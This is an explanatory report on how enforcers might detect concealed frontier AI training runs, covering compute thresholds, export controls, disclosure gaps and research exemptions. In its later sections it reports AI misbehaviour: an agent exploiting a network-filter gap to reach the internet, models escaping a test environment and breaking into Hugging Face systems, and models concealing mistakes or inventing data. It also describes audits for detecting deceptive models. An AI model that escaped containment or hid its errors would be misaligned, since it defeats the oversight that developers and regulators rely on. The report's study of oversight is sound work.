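# What AI developers know that enforcers do not, and whether chip purchases and other signals can reveal concealed projects

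## The rules, the enforcers and the things they can observe

Governments have begun to write rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some researchers propose banning the largest training projects. Such rules need an enforcer, an outside body that detects or punishes violations. This could be a regulator, an export-control agency, a court or, under a treaty, an inspectorate. Developers know facts that enforcers need and cannot easily check, a situation economists call information asymmetry. A developer knows what it is training, why, and with what results, while the enforcer knows only what the developer reports and what can be observed from outside, such as hardware purchases, buildings and electricity use.

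Suppose a research institute orders 4,000 H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia makes for AI work, and tells the seller they are for scientific research. The order would cost about $125 million at the 2025 price for smaller lots given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute may want to model proteins or the climate, run an existing chatbot for thousands of users, or rent the chips out. It may also be about to train a model that it must report by law, or that a future treaty would forbid. What an enforcer can infer from the order depends on what the chips can do, which rule applies, and what else the enforcer can see.

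### What a training run needs

To train a model, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both need compute, which means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the other ingredients of training as data, algorithms and skilled people. At the largest scale, the hardware is often thousands of specialised chips wired together in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.

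Some of these ingredients are easier to observe than others. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm without leaving much trace, but chips are physical objects that an enforcer can count and withhold, and very few firms control the key steps of their supply chain. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute for these reasons. The main weakness, which they concede, is that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute than the leading general models. Enforcers might also be able to observe people, since Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research.

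The size of a training run is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

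Scher and colleagues connect the two units with an example. It assumes that 16 H100s compute in a coarser 8-bit format, which doubles their top speed, and that the training run achieves half of that top speed. The doubling and halving cancel, so each chip delivers about 989 trillion operations per second, and all 16 deliver about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take two years.

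### Duties that begin at a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both impose duties on developers of models above a certain size, but neither forbids large training runs. A developer hiding a project would break these laws by not disclosing the model or by skipping the safety work required for models of that size.

In Europe the threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the Act, the law presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a training run will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below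 the threshold if it performs as well as the most advanced ones. Once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, the developer must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists these powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and ordering corrective measures. The Office can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

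California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the Office summaries of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

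Under the statute, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has started training a model and has used, or "intends to use", more than the threshold amount of computing power. Whether the institute with its 4,000 chips falls under the law can therefore depend on a plan that nobody outside it has seen. The legislature anticipated some of this difficulty and required California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the definitions.

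SB 53 has only recently come into force. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California is still deciding how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It says the law relies on companies to devise and disclose their own safety practices, while giving public bodies some power to check the claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A bipartisan draft of a federal Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI-model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it as of December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

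### Export controls on chips

Export controls apply before any training starts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations. These controls are also law, and the Bureau changed them substantially twice in 2026.

In January the Bureau relaxed its policy on certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200. It now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) indicate what the agency wants to be able to check. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the recipient must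 screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time in a data centre abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends licensing to that arrangement. Exporters now need a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a raised risk that the chips will be passed on. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS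 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule is "interim final", so it applies while the Bureau collects comments.

If the institute were a Malaysian body with no American parent, its order would now need a licence, and the agency would mainly have to establish the end user, the party that will operate the chips. The end user may not be the buyer named on the order. Purpose can also matter, because the restriction on data centres does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show. Whether the same chips serving the same foreign customer need a licence can therefore depend on what they compute.

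### A proposed international limit

None of these laws prohibits a training run because of its size, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would. MIRI is a research organisation whose staff argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could lead to human extinction. The draft is an attempt to specify a verifiable halt.

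The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval. The developer would hand over its code and an estimate of the total compute, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors on the premises would both have to consent in writing before training began. Runs below 10^22 would have no oversight.

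Inspectors cannot see the size of a run from outside a building, so the draft also regulates the hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The threshold of 16 is a compromise. It is high enough that few private individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and low enough that a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues admit that such small clusters would be hard to find. They expect intelligence services to be able to locate sites of around 10,000 chips, say the prospects are unclear at 1,000, and think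 detection may become quite difficult below 100. The institute's 4,000 chips fall between the first two figures, so it is uncertain whether they would be detected.

No government has adopted the draft. It states that the political will does not exist and that its numbers are best guesses. The limits are strict by current standards, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A fixed limit would loosen over time because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year. For this reason, the draft would restrict research as well as hardware. The research restrictions are probably the most contentious part of the plan.

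The table lists the thresholds and how long two stocks of hardware would take to reach them at the speed used in the worked example. The figures for 4,000 chips assume that a large cluster runs as efficiently as a small one.

| Size of run | Consequence | Status, December 2026 | 16 H100s | 4,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring (MIRI draft) | Proposal | 7.3 days | 42 minutes |
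| 10^24 FLOP | Ban (MIRI draft) | Proposal | 2 years | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Law | 20 years | 1 month |
| 10^26 FLOP | "Frontier model" (California's SB 53) | Law | 200 years | Almost 10 months |

An enforcer who knows how many chips an organisation has can estimate the most computing it could do in a given time. An organisation that really has only 16 H100s cannot be hiding a 10^26 run, so the enforcer can leave it alone. The institute has enough chips to pass every threshold in the table within a year, so the enforcer cannot rule out a concealed run from the chip count, though the institute could equally use the chips for protein models that year.

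### Are the chips accounted for, and are they used as declared?

An enforcer has to find out two things about the institute. The first is whether the enforcer knows about all the institute's chips, which depends on whether the 4,000 arrived at the location listed in the paperwork, whether they stayed there, and whether the institute has others. AI chips in use that nobody has told the enforcer about are called undeclared compute. The second is whether the chips the enforcer does know about are being used as their owner declared.

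*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in a similar way. It focuses on large-scale computing, defined as thousands of AI chips in use for several months, so the institute's order would qualify if the chips ran that long. In its scheme, a verifier must confirm that declared uses comply with the rules, which includes checking that models were produced in the way the developer claims. The verifier must also confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either in spare hours at a known data centre or at a site it has never heard of.

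The difference matters because the evidence for one question rarely settles the other. Sales records, licences and serial numbers help with the count, but even a complete register of chips would not show whether a given hall was training a new model or running an old one. An enforcer needs sources closer to the machines for that, such as logs, sensors, inspectors or staff willing to talk. Close monitoring of the registered hall, however, cannot reveal a second hall elsewhere. The ceiling in the table also depends on the count, so it is too low if the institute rents chips abroad in addition to the 4,000.

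### Signals and hard evidence

The order for 4,000 chips is a signal, an observation that makes a violation more likely without proving it. How much it raises the likelihood depends on how often honest buyers place similar orders, and many lawful projects need thousands of chips. The signal would be stronger if the order did not fit the stated purpose, for example if the institute's published work had never needed more than a few dozen chips, or if it employed no one who worked in the scientific field it named. Even then, the enforcer would have little more than grounds for asking questions. Hard evidence is material that would establish the violation, such as training logs, model weights, internal messages or seized hardware. The developer usually holds most of it.

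Whether a hidden cluster is itself a violation or only evidence of one depends on the rule. Suppose inspectors find the 4,000 chips running in a warehouse that appears in no register. Under the MIRI draft, the discovery would establish a violation, because an undeclared cluster of that size is forbidden whatever it computes. Enforcers would not have to prove motive either, because the draft automatically treats unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under export controls, the same chips would be strong evidence of an offence if they had reached an end user who needed a licence and had none. Under SB 53, the discovery would not prove a violation, because owning chips in secret does not breach any duty in that law. California would still have to show that someone had used them, or meant to use them, for a run above 10^26 operations.

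## What developers know that outsiders cannot check

California could prove such a use only with the developer's own records. Developers guard some records as trade secrets, and others because thieves or attackers could exploit them. In other cases, no official has the legal power to demand the record or the expertise to interpret it. Even the people who built a model don't know some facts about it. The remedy depends on the cause. A confidentiality agreement may persuade a company to share a trade secret, but it doesn't help an agency that has no legal power to request records.

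### What a developer's records contain

A developer knows what text, code, images or measurements it used to train a model, and an enforcer could infer a good deal about the model's purpose from this data. A collection of protein structures would support a claim by the institute that its 4,000 chips were for biology, while a huge collection of web pages and code would undermine it. Trade secrecy is the main obstacle to obtaining the data, and privacy is another where the data include personal information. In some places, enforcers also lack the legal power to demand it. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain training data, code and weights (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*), but Congress has not passed it.

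The compute used in a run is a simpler fact. The developer's own systems record which chips worked on which job and for how long, and an enforcer with those logs could work out the total without special expertise. It usually lacks the power to demand them from a developer that no law yet clearly covers. Companies also have commercial reasons not to volunteer them. Figures on how a company divides its compute could reveal its research strategy or alert competitors to a new training run long before release, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

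Failed training runs leave no product. An enforcer who compares a year of chip time with the models a company has declared will find some of that time unaccounted for, and cannot tell how much of it went to genuine failures. The developer knows, but a list of its failures would show rivals which approaches to avoid. The disclosure duties that Kwon and Casper compare cover models, risk assessments and incidents, and none requires a list of abandoned runs.

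Internal test results are hard for outsiders to check for several reasons. Companies publish some results, but they rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether they softened or withheld bad findings, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For security reasons, developers hold back details of how their models might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Outsiders would also need specialist judgement to interpret the raw results.

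Plans are probably the hardest of these facts for outsiders to learn, because an intention may exist only in a few people's messages or conversations. Yet how SB 53 applies can depend on a developer's plans. Companies announce some of them. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but outsiders cannot tell what other plans the company has.

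Even complete access to a developer's records would not reveal what the developer has not discovered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Such gaps matter less for rules based on training compute, because the operations can be counted without understanding the model. They matter more when a rule depends on what the model can do, as with the European Commission's power to designate a model below its compute threshold, because the tests may miss something.

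### Why released models leak information

Once a company releases a model, outsiders begin to learn about it without the company's help. Users report faults, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Even the ordinary interface through which customers send requests can give away more than the developer intended. Researchers have used such interfaces to infer characteristics of a model and to extract some of its training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

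Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within its own organisation without releasing it, creates none of these sources. The model may also be more powerful in practice than anything the public can use. Kwon and Casper note that staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and that a company can allow an internal system to read its private code or start new training runs. Outsiders learn about such a system when the company decides to tell them. The American developer Anthropic, for instance, published test results showing a leap in its Mythos model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing the model, but a developer could have kept such a model secret.

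Public tests of a released model reveal little about how much compute went into it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that information from outside a company is often misleading. An unreleased model still leaves physical traces, such as electricity use, but these traces do not identify the model or its abilities.

### The circular problem of jurisdiction

An agency normally first establishes that an activity falls under its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, checks the facts against the rules and enforces them. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment breaks this order at the first step. Jurisdiction depends on how much compute a developer used, what its model can do and how staff use it, but the agency has no authority to make the developer disclose those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

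Suppose California suspects that the institute is using its 4,000 chips for a training run above 10^26 operations. Such a run would make the institute a frontier developer with legal duties under SB 53, while modelling proteins would not. Officials could tell which it was doing from its logs, but SB 53 gives them no way to demand logs from an organization that may not be covered. They would need some other power, such as a subpoena.

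The Senate bill has the same defect, but more seriously. It would require developers to hand over code, data and weights on request, but officials can request them only from developers they know about. The penalty for not complying, a ban on deployment, would apply only to models released outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years while violating the duty to participate, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

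The table compares what four sets of rules would give an enforcer when a model never leaves its developer. The European entry includes the code of practice that companies can sign as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rules | How the enforcer learns who is covered | What it receives about models in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer notifies the Commission | A high-level description of safety processes, and reports of serious incidents |
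| California's SB 53 | Officials must identify developers themselves | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer registers and renews every two years | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Officials must already know whom to ask | Code, training data and weights, on request |

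New York and the EU partly get around this circular problem by requiring developers to come forward. That works for well-known companies, which could hardly deny that they train large models, but much less well for an organisation like the institute, which could fail to register. A register of developers also doesn't show what each of them is running. It is also unclear how far the EU's rules reach. They apply to a general-purpose model once its developer places it on the market. Kwon and Casper think that most models in regular internal use would meet this condition because the developer builds them into working systems, but they add that key boundaries remain untested.

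Even developers covered by the law decide much of what the enforcer learns. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a risk review before a large developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Developers also set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its abilities may be very different, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. The state has no independent way to check the company's quarterly summary against the underlying results.

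Definitions of risk can also differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it uses legal compute thresholds, while the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. An official comparing reports from different companies would need to know which definitions each had used.

### OpenAI's account of its own pause

In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, and almost everything outsiders know about the episode comes from the company. On 20 September an AI agent working on a search task in a training run was meant to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, in which OpenAI admits that it had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not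 reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Fortune (2026) reported the earlier two-week pause, again relying on OpenAI's account. The company announced then that automated monitors would alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff would have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

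There is little reason to doubt that the September incident happened, since a company gains nothing obvious by inventing a failure of its own controls. The pause is harder to confirm. OpenAI chose which models to include, set the conditions for resuming and judged when it had met them. To check, an enforcer would need the machines' logs, the same records that would expose a concealed run. A frank report about one incident also does not show how many others a company has left out.

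The company also decides when to disclose an incident. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six earlier incidents, the first from the previous October, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In some of these, models had concealed mistakes or invented data. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that the disclosure was voluntary because the industry had no common framework with explicit standards. Under a new procedure, OpenAI promises to report straightforward cases within six business days, and it published its account of the 20 September incident within a week. The procedure allows more time for complex cases, and OpenAI can delay the details if it has legal or security obligations. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold an incident can appeal to its senior leadership.

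In a more serious event that summer, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. The models were being evaluated when they escaped, and the state's SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

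### How much access an audit needs

Three researchers carried out the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Brundage and colleagues find that, more generally, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

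They propose four levels of assurance for audits, in which independent specialists check a company's claims. The auditor relies more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception at the highest. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which would require more access to internal information and less reliance on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. This is a serious limitation for an enforcer, because a developer hiding a project would try to deceive the auditor, and auditors cannot yet promise to detect that.

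Goyal and colleagues tested what auditors gain from data, compute and access to the model by simulating audits with many combinations of the three and comparing the results. Data meant the number of queries or responses the auditor could study. They measured compute by the size of the small neural network that did the auditing. Access ranged from the model's final answers alone to the numbers it computes in its internal stages (layers).

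The task closest to an enforcer's problem was detecting a dishonest developer. The researchers trained 1,500 small models that gave yes-or-no answers. For each query, they produced an honest response and a false one. The false response came from the model's answer to a different input and was chosen to reverse the honest answer while still looking plausible. The auditor's score was the chance that it would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

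When auditors saw only the model's final answers, their detection score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06 and the first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains brought the average to roughly 0.69, including auditors who made very few queries. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little. Final answers alone were therefore useless for detecting this form of cheating, and deeper access helped but did not make detection reliable.

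Other audits needed different resources. Auditors estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people gained more from extra queries and compute than from internal access, because the outputs already contained the relevant information. Auditors detecting lies by four language models (24 to 72 billion weights each) gained most from seeing one internal layer. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. However, auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on new types.

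The researchers knew the right answers in these controlled tests, and better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, and that an auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one with more of another. None of the three tasks involved finding a model that the developer had not mentioned. Even full access to a declared model would not help an auditor find an undeclared one, although records of how the developer allocates its compute might.

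Developers have begun to give outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure environment on the company's premises, discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes and rules on publication. This is far more access than six days and seven questions. But the stated subjects of the assessments are still the alignment of models and the quality of safeguards, so they would not necessarily confirm that the company had declared every training run.

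### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Developers have reasonable grounds to keep some of this information private. They have invested heavily in their models and methods, and a document given to a regulator may reach competitors through a leak, a security breach or a public-records law. Disclosure could also speed up the race between companies. If one revealed that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, others might feel compelled to do the same.

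Theft is a related concern. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, and each additional person or system with access gives thieves another possible way to get them. A detailed description of a company's safeguards might help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around them. Training data and usage records can also contain personal information about people who never agreed to let an auditor see it.

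The usual reply is that information can be confidential and still be available to the enforcer. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Such arrangements cost money and need secure facilities and expert staff, and many agencies have little of either and would have to build them up.

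Developers' incentives to prevent theft are less clear than their arguments imply. An internal model may be more valuable to a thief than anything on sale, yet Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to deploy such models quickly instead of paying for strong security. Outside scrutiny can also improve security. Charnock and colleagues cite a member of METR's staff who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Not all developers oppose more oversight. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and backed California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

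Charnock and colleagues propose that developers should disclose information about internally deployed models, including those also on sale if staff use them for work such as AI research or generating training data. Developers would report how these models relate to public ones and how they score on selected tests, with new scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would also state how long the models work without human direction, who has access to them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the company has tested its safeguards.

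The proposal most directly about compute is that companies report the share of internal inference that goes to these models, averaged over the previous month. This would help an enforcer notice a company shifting its resources towards internal use. But the report would not give the total compute, and the list does not include the compute used in each training run, so an enforcer could not use it to account for a company's chips.

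To protect business secrets, developers would publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Some of those details could become public after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers would still risk a regulator objecting to what it reads, but argue that companies benefit from finding problems before they lead to serious incidents or enforcement action. That is a fair answer to a company that wants to comply, but it gives a developer with a prohibited project no reason to report it. That developer can also cite the same trade secrets, security risks and privacy obligations as an honest one.

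## How a prohibited project can pass as legitimate research

If an enforcer asks the institute about its 4,000 chips, it will probably say they are for research. That claim is hard to refute because permitted and prohibited AI work look alike. A team training a protein model and a team training a banned general-purpose model may use the same chips, hire from the same small pool of engineers and run much of the same code. Both would describe their work as training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The projects differ in purpose, scale or result, and a purchase order shows an enforcer only the maximum possible scale.

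Lawful and banned activities overlap most at organisations that already do advanced work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could check compliance with a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would ban some research and allow some under monitoring. He treats an organisation as high-risk if its lawful work resembles the banned kind. Today's leading AI companies would qualify, since they could keep serving their existing models after frontier research became illegal. An inspector who found thousands of busy chips and many experts at such a company could not infer a violation, because the company would be allowed to have both.

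A prohibited project could use its resemblance to legitimate research to claim a legal exemption for research, misdescribe its purpose, report its work in parts that each stay below a threshold, or buy its chips through a respectable institution.

### Research exemptions in law

The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", but it does not define this phrase. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the exemption is narrow because "sole" rules out anything with a second use, and because the Act's preamble keeps other systems within the law even if researchers use them. The preamble also contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes on the market or into service. On this reading, the Act would apply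 to a company that uses an internal model to speed up work on its next product. Kwon and Casper read the provision the same way, and their examples of exempt systems are ones built to study safety or how models work internally.

Pistillo interprets the undefined phrase using the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product research by scale and purpose. Scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product or process, and can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale. By analogy, 4,000 chips running for months would be hard to describe as laboratory scale. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and the chemicals law doesn't settle whether scale or purpose counts more when a small project aims at a product or a large one doesn't.

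The exemption would be wider if "scientific research" had the same meaning as in the preamble to the EU's data protection law, where the term is broad and includes technological development and privately funded work. Even then, a developer would have to show that research was the only purpose. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to mixed cases, such as a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science. Pistillo thinks the Act's wording could exempt one without the other. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, reported that stakeholders had asked for more detailed clarification of the research exemptions.

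The Act separately excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes into use. For an internal model, that moment may be hard to identify. Kwon and Casper point out that staff can move gradually from trying out a model to relying on it, without anyone deciding to deploy it. A developer could therefore claim that the model was still an experiment, whether or not it believed this.

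The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York from the state's frontier-AI law "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, without that qualification. The section does not specify which parts of a project are exempt when a university and a company share chips, staff or results. The final law also leaves out "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

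California has no broad explicit exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compares California's law with New York's. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, still a bill, would cover developers of systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It would cover a company automating its own research if that research counted as such a use, which Kwon and Casper consider arguable.

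The law would therefore treat the institute differently in different places. It could use New York's exemption only if it were an accredited university. In California, its academic status would probably make no difference. In Europe, the outcome would depend on whether research was its only purpose. The university exemption probably matters little now, because few universities have enough hardware for a run of 10^26 operations. It could matter more if legislators lowered the thresholds.

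### Misdescribed purposes

An accurate description of a project can still leave an enforcer unable to tell what the project is for. In January 2026 the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese institution that does military research, awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. The work was fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to procurement records reported by Baptista (2026) in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Both are standard methods for adapting a model and could be used for a student's project, a commercial chatbot or a tool for attacking computer networks.

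Developers can also present work on a model's abilities as safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers should not have to count compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a company could reduce its regulatory burden by doing less safety work. They admit that the line between safety and ability work is unclear and that developers may exploit this, so they would require developers to justify each exclusion in a form that an auditor can check.

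Researchers can also misdescribe their work by accident. Scher notes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and a method that a team develops to reduce the computing power climate models need might do the same for language models. Deliberate misdescription is an old problem, seen in false export papers and in weapons programmes run under civilian cover. An enforcer who finds that a description was wrong still has to establish whether anyone knew it was wrong.

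### Projects reported in parts

Someone has to decide which operations count towards a compute threshold, even though such thresholds look more objective than rules based on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe how a narrow count can leave out much of the work behind a model. It may omit the compute used to create or select training data, to train a larger "teacher" model whose answers the final model learns to imitate, or to train and test versions that developers later discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only the end-to-end training run and excluding discarded branches. Casper and colleagues argue that such rules would let developers keep substantial parts of their work from regulators.

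Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model used in part of V3's training. DeepSeek was open about what it had left out, so this is narrow accounting rather than concealment, but it shows how far a stated total can fall short of the resources behind a model when the developer chooses what to include.

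A developer could also disguise a large project by dividing it into smaller ones. Suppose the institute reports five projects of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each is a fifth of the European threshold, so together they reach it. The five projects could produce separate scientific models or be stages in building one model. The chip logs would show the same total either way, so the enforcer would need to know whether the output of one project went into the next.

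Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a developer spends on a model, with limited exceptions for safety work and for free resources that others have released. Organisations that formally collaborate on a model would count as one developer. Regulators might also count components that the developer itself had released shortly before, for example in the previous six months. Exceeding either a spending threshold or a compute threshold would trigger the rules, because a project can use little money but a lot of compute, or the reverse.

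They would also require an itemised report that an auditor could check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion. An enforcer could compare the items with the total capacity of the developer's chips and ask about any difference. Some ambiguity would remain because, for instance, basic research may contribute to several later models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. The paper sets out principles without applying them to any particular law, so regulators would still have to write the detailed standards.

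### Respectable institutions as buyers

Universities often buy powerful computers, so a university's name on an order attracts less suspicion than an unknown company's. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security threats through public records, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million). The buyers were in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen and Kunming.

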